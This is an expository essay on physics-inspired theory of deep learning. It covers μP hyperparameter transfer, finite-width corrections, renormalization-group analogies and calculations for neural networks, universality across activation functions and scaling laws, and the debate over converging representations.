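The small network shows why. Engineers typically draw each weight with variance one over the number of inputs to its layer and use one learning rate for all layers. With no factor in front of the sum, U then has variance 1, V has variance 1/n, and Θ is about n + 1. For squared error on one example, the curvature at the minimum equals Θ, so the stability threshold limits the learning rate to about 2/(n + 1), which is 0.02 at width 100 and 0.0002 at width 10,000. Under μP, the width drops out of the training equations, so the same η₀ works for every wide network. Neural-tangent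 scaling also removes the width from this limit, but the hidden layers still adapt less in wider networks, so a small model is a poorer guide to a large one than under μP.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 on transformers of several widths, trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual conventions but stayed nearly constant under μP, so with μP an engineer could find it on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. Simon and colleagues reproduce the result.

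Hyperparameter transfer is the most useful practical result of the theory of wide networks, though it comes from choosing the right limit and not from the 1/n corrections. The theory doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well, because it describes infinitely wide networks, and real ones are far narrower than the number of examples they train on. Transfer is useful only if the best hyperparameters stop changing at modest widths. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows under μP, and that these approximately determine the best hyperparameters.

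### Three transformers

Dinan and colleagues tested the wide-network theory on larger models. They calculated how a transformer's starting weights and learning rates should depend on width, for each group of parameters. Their optimizer, AdamW, moves every parameter by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient. A neuron that sums n inputs therefore responds n times as strongly to a change in its weights as to a change in a single number added to the sum. To balance the two, the added number needs a learning rate n times that of the weights. Positional embeddings, which encode the position of each piece of input, are added in this way, but engineers usually give them the same learning rate as everything else.

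| Model | Task | Parameters | Width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Sorting images into 1,000 classes | 86 million | 768 | Neural-tangent scaling beat standard practice |
| BART-large | Restoring corrupted text | 405 million | 1,024 | Standard practice marginally better |
| R2C2 | Restoring corrupted text | 2.7 billion | 2,048 | Neural-tangent scaling learned faster early on |

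In the image experiment, which was the most careful, the researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each scaling, then repeated the best run with three random starts. The scaling from the theory gave higher accuracy and fewer sudden spikes midway through training. At the best settings, the ordinary weights had nearly the same learning rate as in the standard runs, but the positional embeddings had one nearly a thousand times higher, so the researchers attribute the gain to the embeddings. Of the four scalings tested, the halfway scaling did best and μP did worst.

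The text experiments are weaker evidence. For BART-large, the researchers tuned only the learning rate and compared single runs, though the theory's scaling did lose less performance when they lowered the learning rate. They did not tune R2C2 at all and stopped training it after 15,000 steps of a schedule designed for 200,000.

Each model also had only one width, so the experiments mainly tested how the learning rates of different parameter groups should compare at a given width. A scaling rule predicts how settings should change as a network widens. The poor result for μP therefore does not contradict the evidence that its learning rates transfer across widths. Dinan and colleagues also calculated only to leading order, because including the 1/n corrections would have quadrupled the length of the paper, so their experiments do not test those corrections.

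### The Discretization Hypothesis

The two scalings suggest different roles for finite width. In Roberts and Yaida's theory, a network learns features only at finite width, through the 1/n corrections. With μP, the infinite network already learns features, and a finite network seems to be a rough approximation of it.

Simon and colleagues call the second view the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that finite size typically makes a network perform worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, time, memory and compute. They compare this to simulating a fluid on a computer by dividing space and time into small cells, where smaller cells reduce the error but take more computing. Width and depth would correspond to space and time, and the learning rate, batch size and dataset size might also fit the analogy. Simon and colleagues say that many theorists believe the hypothesis, but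 that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

They also say that the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit from finite size that cannot be achieved in any other way. The feature learning in Roberts and Yaida's theory does not qualify, because μP provides it at infinite width. A better candidate would be a family of networks, trained with μP on many tasks, whose test loss was lowest at some moderate width. Experimenters would also have to show that the wider networks could not catch up through other changes, such as stronger weight decay or earlier stopping. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always propose another change.

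Scaling laws offer some evidence against a best finite size, because larger language models usually reach a lower loss on the same amount of text. The Chinchilla formula can't settle the question, however, because it assumes that the parameter term in the loss falls steadily with size.

The hypothesis also requires a unique limit that finite networks approximate, but there are at least two limits for depth. In a very deep network with residual connections, theorists have to scale down each layer's contribution to keep the total finite. If they divide it by the depth, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer, and if they divide it by the square root of the depth, the signal changes randomly. Transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two cases, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which is more important to study.

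### When the corrections are not small

A correction of order 1/n can still have a large effect if something else grows along with n. The number of training examples, P, is the obvious candidate. A Bayesian version of the small linear network shows the effect exactly. Instead of training one network, draw many random ones and keep those that fit the data. The input is now a list of numbers, at least as many as there are examples, and

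$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i\,(U_i\cdot x)$$

For given V, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance S times x·x′, where S is the average of the Vᵢ². Before the data arrive, S is close to 1. Let a = P/n, and let r be the average squared size of the targets relative to what the network expects when S = 1. Multiplying the probability of each S by the probability it gives to the targets, for large n and P, yields

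$$\log \text{probability} \approx -\frac{n}{2}\left[S-(1-a)\ln S+\frac{ar}{S}\right]$$

The most probable S therefore satisfies S² − (1 − a)S − ar = 0. If r = 1, the targets are as large as expected and S stays at 1. For other values of r, expanding to first order in small a gives S ≈ 1 + a(r − 1). The table compares this approximation with the exact solution for r = 4.

| Examples per neuron, P/n | Exact S | First correction |
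|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 31.0 |

The first correction is accurate when the width is much larger than the number of examples. With ten examples per neuron, it is almost ten times too large, and real networks usually have many more examples per neuron than that. The exact S levels off at 4, the value that matches the size of the targets.

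The quadratic equation gives S without assuming that its change is small, so theorists call the method non-perturbative. In 2021, Li and Sompolinsky studied deep linear networks with P and n growing together. Zohar Ringel and colleagues, among others, developed non-perturbative theories of networks with non-linear layers. Simon and colleagues say that this line of work starts from the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide Bayesian network, then reintroduces finite width with approximations that let the network's features adapt to the data. The approach is an answer to the criticism that corrections to the infinite limit can describe only weak feature learning.

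The linear example is simpler than those theories because the data change only the overall size of its kernel, which leaves the average prediction unchanged. The average prediction changes only if the kernel changes shape, with more weight on the input directions that matter for the targets. Those theories describe the collection of networks that fit the data, and a single network from one training run can differ from that collection.

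## The renormalization group: analogy and calculation

Physicists had to handle corrections too large for perturbation theory long before anyone applied the method to neural networks. In a magnet near its critical temperature, fluctuations at every length scale matter at once, so an expansion in a weak interaction fails. The renormalization group (RG) handles these scales one at a time by averaging over the finest details, rescaling what remains so that it resembles the original system, and repeating.

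Claims that link RG to neural networks range from loose analogies to working calculations. Useful questions for judging them are what the theorist averages over, what she rescales, and whether the result predicts anything new.

### Coarse-graining a magnet

The Ising model is the standard simplified model of a magnet. In one dimension it is a row of spins sᵢ, each +1 or −1, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(J Σᵢ sᵢsᵢ₊₁). When the coupling J is large, neighbouring spins tend to align, as they do at low temperature.

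To coarse-grain the row, sum over every second spin. A spin s between neighbours p and q contributes

$$\sum_{s=\pm1}e^{Js(p+q)} = 2\cosh\big(J(p+q)\big)$$

This is 2cosh(2J) if p and q agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling J′ between p and q has the same effect if e^(2J′) = cosh(2J), which is equivalent to

$$\tanh J' = \tanh^2 J$$

The remaining spins are two spacings apart, so halving all lengths restores the original spacing. The result is an Ising row with a weaker coupling. Starting from J = 1, successive steps give couplings of 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01.

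A fixed point is a description that coarse-graining and rescaling leave unchanged. There are two here: J = 0, where the spins are independent, and J = ∞, where they are all aligned. Every finite coupling flows to zero, so a long row of spins is not magnetized at any temperature above absolute zero.

In two dimensions, physicists use block spins, an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. They divide the lattice into squares of 2 × 2 spins and replace each square with one variable. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) uses the average of the four spins. Each step doubles the lattice spacing and creates new couplings between more distant blocks. Magnets with a nearest-neighbour coupling below about 0.441 flow towards independent spins, and those above it flow towards full alignment. At the critical value, the flow leads to a fixed point between these two, where the pattern of spins looks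 statistically the same at every scale.

A coupling is relevant if it grows under these steps, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays the same. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give an example in which the value x varies smoothly over a plane, as brightness does in an image. Minus the logarithm of its probability is

$$H = \int\left[g_0x^2+g_1(\nabla x)^2+g_2(\nabla^2x)^2+\dots\right]d^2r$$

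Averaging over blocks of b × b pixels and rescaling changes the couplings to

$$g_i' = b^{\,2-2i}\,g_i$$

With b = 2, five steps multiply g₀ by 1,024, leave g₁ unchanged and divide g₂ by 1,024. Someone interested in the large-scale pattern can therefore ignore g₂ and the couplings after it. This is why physical systems that differ in their irrelevant couplings can behave alike at large scales.

### The mapping to Boltzmann machines

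*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) makes the best-known link to deep learning. It studies restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a layer of visible units that hold the data and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. An energy function E(v, h) sets the probability of each combination of visible values v and hidden values h. Training adjusts E to make the distribution of the visible units match that of the data as closely as possible. Engineers can then stack machines, using the hidden values of one as the data for the next.

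Mehta and Schwab compared this with an approximate form of RG, also due to Kadanoff, in which a function T(v, h) couples the original spins v to a smaller set of new spins h. If the original spins have the Hamiltonian H(v), which is minus the logarithm of their probability up to a constant, summing over them gives a Hamiltonian for the new ones:

$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{\,T(v,h)-H(v)}$$

If T = H − E, the right-hand side becomes the sum of e^(−E) over v, which is proportional to the Boltzmann machine's probability for h. The hidden units therefore have the same distribution as the coarse-grained spins.

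The algebra is correct but proves little, because it works for any energy function. Mehta and Schwab themselves note that the correspondence holds for every Boltzmann machine. It therefore can't explain why training would find an energy function that keeps large-scale features. Kadanoff's method is exact when T satisfies the trace condition

$$\sum_h e^{\,T(v,h)} = 1 \quad\text{for every } v$$

This condition holds when the machine reproduces the data perfectly, in which case T is the logarithm of the probability of h given v. But any rule for drawing h from v satisfies the condition, even one that picks h at random, independently of v. Physicists get a useful coarse-graining because they choose a rule that preserves the large-scale pattern.

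Their experiment is more suggestive. They trained a stack of layers with 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on tens of thousands of samples from a 40 × 40 Ising model slightly above its critical temperature. The design did not encode which spins were neighbours. After training, each hidden unit was connected to a compact block of spins, and the blocks were larger in higher layers. The 25 top units were enough to reconstruct the rough pattern of a sample.

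However, they added a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, so each hidden unit could depend on only a few spins. Neighbouring spins are the most strongly correlated, so any efficient compression with few connections would probably pick local blocks. They also didn't calculate the couplings between hidden units or check whether these changed from layer to layer as RG requires. The stack coarse-grains the data, but they didn't rescale anything or make a new prediction.

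### The dispute over the mapping

*Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020), a review, calls the mapping paper very influential. Lin and Tegmark raised an early objection to it in the 2016 version of their paper. They used a counterexample to argue that a coarse-graining can preserve the free energy (minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(−H) over all configurations) without preserving the probabilities of the original spins.

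Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed with the general point but replied that their own paper had relied on the stronger trace condition. A single spin shows how this condition is stronger than preserving the free energy. Suppose e^(−H) is 1.5 for up and 0.5 for down, so the probability of up is three quarters. If the sum of e^T over h is 2/3 for up and 2 for down, both weights become 1. Their total is still 2, so the free energy is unchanged, but the probability of up falls to one half. The trace condition forbids this because it requires the sum to be 1 for up and down separately. Lin and Tegmark's counterexample broke the condition in the same way. Schwab and Mehta conceded that a typo in their paper, an "if and only if" that should have run in one direction, may have caused the misunderstanding.

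The reply settles the mathematical question in Mehta and Schwab's favour but deliberately leaves aside the other objections. Lin and colleagues dropped the counterexample from the version published in 2017 and kept a more basic complaint. They argue that renormalization only makes sense once someone has specified which features matter. A physicist can replace the positions and velocities of 10²³ particles in a liquid with a temperature because she already knows that she wants to predict whether the liquid will burn a finger. They therefore class renormalization as a kind of supervised learning, in which the target is given, whereas Mehta and Schwab's machines train without a target.

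Lin and colleagues allow one exception, a structure from quantum physics called MERA. Fitting MERA to a quantum state is unsupervised, but MERA's special pattern of connections makes the result an RG flow. A generic network doesn't have that pattern, so the exception supports the objection. The review describes a comparison, earlier than Mehta and Schwab's, that turned MERA into a learning algorithm.

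### Depth as a flow

Yaida has a stronger case for comparing the layers of a wide network to an RG flow, because the comparison comes with equations. The two-point function K changes from layer to layer by a fixed rule, as J does from step to step in the Ising row. With tanh and critical starting weights, K = 0 is a fixed point that the network approaches slowly. With critical ReLU weights, every value of K is fixed. Small deviations are relevant if the response factor χ is above one and irrelevant if it is below one.

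Averaging over the neurons of one layer gives the distribution of the next. Unlike a block-spin step, this does not reduce the number of variables when the layers have equal width, and it does not blur the input. The nearest thing to rescaling is choosing the weight variance C_W to keep the signal the same size. Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, observe that the notion of scale varies considerably among works that apply RG to random networks.

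The layer recursion produced predictions, such as stable gradients at criticality and corrections that grow with the ratio of depth to width. But these follow from the recursion alone, without the analogy to the renormalization group, and many kinds of repeated calculation have fixed points. The recursion also describes only networks at random initialization. After training, each layer has its own learned weights, so a single rule no longer covers them all.

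### Inference as a flow

Berman, Klinger and others have connected RG with Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts from a spread of possible networks, and each training example narrows it. Removing examples widens it again, and this loss of information acts as the coarse-graining. For example, if someone estimates a number from noisy measurements, and her initial uncertainty and the noise both have variance 1, then her variance after D measurements is 1/(1 + D). Removing the measurements one by one raises it from 0.01 at 99 measurements to 0.5 at one and 1 at none.

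For a network, the flow runs from the function that generated the data, at the fine-scale or ultraviolet end, to a random network, at the large-scale or infrared end. Jefferson and colleagues point out that the quantities this flow preserves best are the hardest to learn, which is awkward for a theory of what networks learn. They also wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, this work had not yet predicted analytically how well a network generalizes. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel add in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) that the flow has no rescaling step. The connection is a precise statement about probability distributions, but without rescaling it offers no way to classify couplings as relevant or irrelevant.

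### Averaging over the modes a network cannot learn

Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel run the flow towards what the network can learn. They start from the Gaussian process that describes a very wide network and split its output into kernel modes, as in the theories of scaling exponents. With P training examples and a strong ridge ρ, the model learns this share of the mode with eigenvalue λₖ:

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\rho/P}$$

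They average over the unlearnable modes, those with λₖ much smaller than ρ/P.

When the ridge is very strong, the modes don't interact, and removing some of them changes nothing else. With a weaker ridge they do interact, because a finite set of examples can't separate them perfectly. An unlearnable mode then looks like noise in the labels, and to a first approximation removing it adds its eigenvalue to the ridge. If λₖ = k⁻², removing every mode beyond the thousandth adds about 0.001. The ridge is thus a coupling that flows as modes are removed, and the flow stops at the first learnable mode, which depends on the amount of data.

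Theorists already knew that a finite sample acts as an extra ridge, and this calculation explains why in RG terms. For kernels with power-law spectra, it recovers known scaling laws. Its new result is that the effective ridge varies from one input to another when the unlearnable modes are correlated with one another. The calculation has no rescaling step.

### Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel's calculation

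Peraza Coppola and colleagues add the missing step. They consider networks that train by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise until their outputs settle into a stable distribution. At infinite width, with a strong ridge and an average over datasets, the action is

$$\text{action} = \frac12\sum_k\frac{f_k^2}{\lambda_k}+\frac{P}{2\rho}\sum_k(f_k-c_k)^2$$

where fₖ and cₖ are the components of the output and the target in mode k. The learned share of each mode follows the formula above. (The sentence below this formula in their paper has its two inequalities reversed.) They assume the same power laws as the theories of scaling exponents, λₖ = k⁻ᵇ for the spectrum and cₖ² = k⁻ᵃ for the target. The first term of the action is then proportional to kᵇfₖ². For b = 2, it has the form of the kinetic energy in a field theory, with the mode number k in place of momentum. The factor P/ρ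 plays the part of a mass. The two terms balance at the learnability cutoff

$$k_P = \left(\frac{P}{\rho}\right)^{1/b}$$

where the network learns half of the target's component. With b = 1.2 and ρ = 3.98, the values in one of their simulations, the cutoff is mode 100 for 1,000 examples and mode 56 for 500. Beyond the cutoff, the outputs fluctuate without a characteristic scale, like the spins of a critical magnet.

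One RG step for these modes has three parts:

1. Average over the modes between Λ/ℓ and Λ, where Λ is the highest mode and ℓ is slightly larger than 1.
2. Multiply the remaining mode numbers by ℓ, so that the highest is Λ again.
3. Rescale the outputs to keep the form of the action.

After these steps P/ρ has become ℓᵇP/ρ, so the mass is relevant. The flow ends when the highest remaining mode is the learnability cutoff.

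**Scaling intervals.** The network described so far is Gaussian. Finite width, or a loss other than squared error, adds interactions, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues study one of the form

$$P\,U\left[\sum_k(f_k-c_k)^2\right]^2$$

In an ordinary field theory, such a term changes by a definite power of ℓ at each step, called its scaling dimension. Here each error fₖ − cₖ contributes a factor of ℓ^(a/2) and each of the two sums a factor of 1/ℓ, which gives 2(a − 1). But this count treats the sums as smooth integrals over k. That is correct for the average error, which varies smoothly from mode to mode. Random fluctuations in different modes are independent, so a pair of them contributes only if both belong to the same mode, and this costs another factor of ℓ. The interaction therefore has a scaling interval,

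$$2(a-1)-1 \;\le\; \gamma \;\le\; 2(a-1)$$

The interaction is strictly relevant if the whole interval is above zero, which requires a > 1.5, and strictly irrelevant if the whole interval is below zero, which requires a < 1. In their simulations a was 1.3, so the interval ran from −0.4 to 0.6 and the interaction was neither.

The theory without interactions, U = 0, is the Gaussian fixed point. When a > 1, the interaction weakens towards the high modes, which physicists call asymptotic freedom after a similar effect in the theory of quarks. More data moves the learnability cutoff into those high modes, so networks with different interactions should behave more and more like the same Gaussian process. When a < 1, the fixed point is unstable, and the sum of the squares of the target's components grows without limit with the number of modes.

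Peraza Coppola and colleagues see this as consistent with the finding by Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan that adapting features improves the training-time exponent only on rough targets. The two results may agree less closely than they suggest, because a target is usually defined as too rough for its kernel whenever a is below b + 1, and this includes many cases where the fixed point is stable.

Ordinary magnets in three dimensions have another fixed point, named after Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher, at which the interaction is not zero. The network theory has no conventional equivalent. In the simplest case, a = b + 1, the mass r changes as

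$$\ell\,\frac{dr}{d\ell} = b\,r+4\Lambda PU\left(m^2+\frac{v}{\ell}\right)$$

where m is the average error in the mode at the top of the range and v is its variance. The first term comes from rescaling and the second from the modes removed. Because ℓ appears on the right-hand side, the balance between them shifts as the flow proceeds, and no point stays fixed.

The calculation predicts the power of P with which each part of the loss falls, and the powers of P in the corrections due to interactions.

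| Part of the loss | Exponent without interactions | Exponents of the corrections | Values for a = 1.3, b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | (a − 1)/b | 2(a − 1)/b and (a + b − 2)/b | 0.25; 0.50 and 0.42 |
| Variance | (b − 1)/b | (a + b − 2)/b and 2(b − 1)/b | 0.17; 0.42 and 0.33 |

The corrections fall faster than the main terms, as asymptotic freedom implies, but only slightly. With these values, the slowest correction shrinks relative to the leading term as P to the power −1/6, so reducing its share tenfold takes a million times as much data. A fit to an ordinary range of dataset sizes would therefore give an exponent that differs from the one that holds in the limit of large P.

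Peraza Coppola and colleagues checked the theory against simulations with a weak interaction. The theory predicted the error in each mode better than the Gaussian theory or a first-order perturbative correction did, though its predictions deviated slightly from the simulations near the learnability cutoff.

They also used the flow to transfer settings between datasets. Cutting the data from 1,000 examples to 500 raised the errors. They then set the ridge and the interaction strength to the values given by the flow, and the errors in the shared modes matched those of the larger system. Without interactions, the rule is to halve the ridge along with the data, which keeps P/ρ constant. They describe the method as an artificial form of hyperparameter transfer that relies heavily on the strong ridge, and they leave a rule for changing the width to future work.

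The strong ridge also limits the theory. With it, differences between random datasets can be ignored, but the approximation then predicts the same training and test loss. The paper also doesn't compare the theory's exponents with the scaling laws of real networks. Of the proposals so far, this one has the most complete RG procedure and makes new quantitative predictions, though these are for networks close to the lazy regime and for simulations that share the theory's assumptions.

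### Renormalization as a tool for interpretability

Some physicists who work on AI safety want to use RG in interpretability, the effort to explain what a trained network computes internally. A network's output depends on a vast number of interactions between features, which are the patterns its internal values represent. They propose treating most of these interactions as fine detail, averaging over them, and keeping an effective theory of the few that matter at the chosen scale. They describe many of their research questions as speculative.

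Researchers have yet to settle what the scale should be. Width, depth and some property of the data are all candidates, and each leads to a different flow. Grouping spins into blocks works because nearby spins interact most strongly, but features have no agreed distance between them, so it is unclear which ones to group. Lin and colleagues' objection also applies, since researchers have to decide which behaviour of the network to preserve before they can dismiss anything as detail. A useful first result would be a rule for discarding interactions that preserves the chosen behaviour on new inputs better than dropping the weakest ones.

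## Universality: which details of a network stop mattering

Universality is the sharing of the same large-scale behaviour by systems that differ in detail. Physicists know it best from critical points. Below its critical temperature T_c, a fluid can separate into liquid and vapour, and the difference between their densities shrinks to zero as the temperature T rises towards T_c:

$$\text{density difference} \approx B\left(1-\frac{T}{T_c}\right)^{0.326}$$

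In 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, including neon, xenon and methane, relative to their values at the critical point. They fell on nearly one curve, with an exponent close to one third. A magnet whose atoms can point only up or down loses its magnetization with the same exponent as it nears its critical temperature. The critical temperature T_c and the curve's amplitude B vary from one material to another, but the exponent depends only on a few features, such as the number of dimensions and the directions in which the atoms can point. It is about 0.37 for magnets whose atoms can point in any direction, and 1/8 for up-or-down magnets in two dimensions. Systems with the same exponents form a universality class. They differ in irrelevant couplings, which shrink under coarse-graining.

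The word "universality" has three weaker uses in deep learning. It can mean that some activation functions carry signals through deep random networks in the same way, that different architectures and optimizers can reach similar losses or scaling exponents, or that separately trained networks can learn similar representations.

### Classes of activation functions

Roberts and Yaida classify activation functions by how K, the average squared preactivation, changes from layer to layer in a deep random network with critical starting weights. Their scale-invariant class contains functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs where ReLU has none. Doubling the input to such a function doubles the output, so each layer scales signals of every size by the same factor, and with critical weights K stays constant across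 layers.

A second class contains tanh and other smooth functions that pass through zero. Near zero, such a function is

$$\sigma(z) = \sigma_1 z+\tfrac12\sigma_2z^2+\tfrac16\sigma_3z^3+\dots$$

With C_b = 0 and C_W = 1/σ₁², averaging σ² over Gaussian z gives

$$K^{(\ell+1)} \approx K^{(\ell)} + a\,\big(K^{(\ell)}\big)^2, \qquad a = \frac{\sigma_3}{\sigma_1}+\frac34\left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\right)^2$$

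If a is negative, K falls as 1/(|a|ℓ), which is 1/(2ℓ) for tanh (a = −2) and 1/ℓ for the sine function (a = −1). The power of ℓ is the same but the constant differs, as with the fluids.

The two classes also treat pairs of inputs differently. The table shows how very wide networks behave after many layers and gives the finite-width excess Q/K² − 1.

| Function | Class | K | Angle between two inputs | Excess |
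|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Scale-invariant | Constant | Constant | 2L/n |
| ReLU | Scale-invariant | Constant | Falls as 3π/ℓ | 5L/n |
| tanh | tanh-like | 1/(2ℓ) | Settles at a constant | 2L/(3n) |
| Sine | tanh-like | 1/ℓ | Settles at a constant | 2L/(3n) |

In a randomly initialized ReLU network, two inputs that start at right angles are only about 5 degrees apart after 100 layers, so the network barely distinguishes them. In a tanh network the signals shrink with depth, but the angle between them does not shrink toward zero. The excess kurtosis of the outputs is the same for tanh and sine to leading order, because the activation's cubic coefficient cancels out of it. Within the scale-invariant class, which includes ReLU, the excess kurtosis varies with the activation's slopes on either side of zero.

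An activation function's appearance is a poor guide to its class. GELU looks like a rounded ReLU, but its a = 6/π is positive, so small signals grow, and Roberts and Yaida put it in a different class, whose critical point has a non-zero K.

Of the three uses of "universality", this one is closest to the physicist's because its classes follow from a calculation, though that calculation covers only random starting weights.

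### Losses and exponents

Simon and colleagues note that convolutional networks and transformers classify images about equally well when they have the same compute, data and training recipe. Similar performance at one size is weaker evidence of universality than similar exponents, since two loss curves can cross at that size and differ everywhere else. Hestness and colleagues found that the data exponent barely changed when they changed the recurrent network, but it was several times larger for images than for text, though they used a different measure of error. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the parameter exponent varied with the complexity of the text and perhaps with the training set-up, while the data exponent hardly changed with the text. Overall, the data seem to matter more than the design of the network.

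This universality is looser than in magnets, where exponents change only with a few features such as dimension and symmetry. In the kernel theories of scaling, the exponent varies continuously with the powers a and b that describe the target and the spectrum, so every dataset could have its own exponent. But two kernels with the same a and b have the same exponent, however much their modes differ.

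Simon and colleagues suggest that the data also explain why one learning algorithm works on so many tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a strategy that generalizes on arbitrary data, so the datasets on which deep learning succeeds must share some structure. Images and sounds have power-law spectra and patterns at many scales, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues see a hint of universality in the way scaling laws persist when the architecture changes. Their theory of wide networks gives this idea a definite form. If a is above 1, the interactions fade as the amount of data grows, and details of the network stop mattering, though the powers in the data still set the exponents.

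### Similar representations

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that a layer computes for it. Researchers compare two networks by checking whether they place the same inputs close together, since the lists may differ in length and order and so cannot be matched number by number. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the k closest inputs in each network and calculated the share that appeared in both sets.

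Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets, and found that models that did well on more visual tasks had more similar representations. They also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

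They gave three reasons to expect this. Few representations work for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to contain the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also derived convergence in an idealized world where every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, x and y, occurred close together. With enough data, the best such network has representations f for which

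$$f(x)\cdot f(y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} + \text{constant}$$

where P(x, y) is the probability that the two observations occur together. The right-hand side depends only on how often the underlying events coincide, so it is the same for pictures and captions. Real pictures and captions do not correspond one to one, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." When they used more detailed captions, the agreement rose, as the argument suggests it should.

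The agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give a baseline in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Two unrelated representations of n inputs share, on average, a fraction k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, which is about 0.01 for the 10 neighbours and 1,024 picture–caption pairs in their version of the experiment. A score of 0.16 is therefore well above chance, but the language and vision representations still share fewer than two of ten neighbours on average.

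Gröger and colleagues also showed that some measures rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Its chance level grows with the ratio of width to the number of inputs, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in their experiment. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

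To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the whole search over layers after each shuffle. They took a high quantile of the shuffled scores as a threshold, then rescaled:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \max\left(\frac{\text{score}-\text{threshold}}{1-\text{threshold}},\,0\right)$$

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language-model performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry. They called this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one.

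In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest neighbours are local and ignore distances while CKA is global and uses them. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs (the minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that two networks shared. This agreement also survived calibration and generally grew with model capacity. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

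That last result depends partly on how strict the requirement is. You and colleagues multiplied each shared link by exp(−|log r|/τ), where r is the ratio of its normalized lengths in the two networks. At their moderate setting, τ = 0.01, a 10 per cent mismatch reduces a link's weight to less than a ten-thousandth, so two very similar networks could fail the test. The 2026 paper *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* notes that researchers do not yet agree on what the representations converge to.

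Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, show a more striking agreement in their outputs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, trained different models on the same set of small photographs, then generated images from the same starting noise without adding randomness along the way. The images were often nearly identical. They counted two images as a match if a copy-detection network gave them a similarity above 0.6. Among seven models, including one built on a transformer, even the least similar pair of models matched about 70 per cent of the time. Two older kinds of image generator did not show this agreement.

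With little training data, the networks agree because they all approach the best possible denoiser for a finite set of images, as Zhang and colleagues showed. That denoiser reproduces the training images. With more data, the networks generate new images and still agree, so they must depart from that denoiser in the same way. Zhang and colleagues think the networks have all learned the true distribution of images, while Simon and colleagues see evidence of shared inductive biases, the preferences that lead a network to one solution over another. Both could be right. When the models had to fill in missing parts of an image, agreement dropped sharply between transformers and U-Nets, an older convolutional design.

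### From universality to toy models

Universality would justify much of the work on toy models. If the members of a class behave alike, a theorist can solve the simplest one and apply the answer to the rest. Simon and colleagues argue similarly that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what the systems have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of them.

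Batterman and Rice (2014) defended this reasoning philosophically in *Minimal Model Explanations*. One of their examples is a lattice gas, in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and collide by simple rules. It looks nothing like water, yet its average motion reproduces the flow of real fluids. Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains this flow because theorists can show why the details that distinguish fluids from one another, and from the model, are irrelevant, not because the model shares features with real fluids. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* turns this into a rule that modellers may use an idealized model to explain a system if both belong to the same universality class. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* adds that modellers often look for minimal models within a class instead of a mechanism common to all its members.

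Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, replied that this account cannot explain why explanation runs in only one direction. A lattice gas helps explain the flow of water, but water does not explain the lattice gas, even though both belong to the same class. He also argued that the account risks becoming the view it opposes, in which the explanation comes from shared features. He added that an explanation can cite shared features without explaining why they are so common. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that the renormalization group alone cannot answer the questions that Batterman and Rice set for it.

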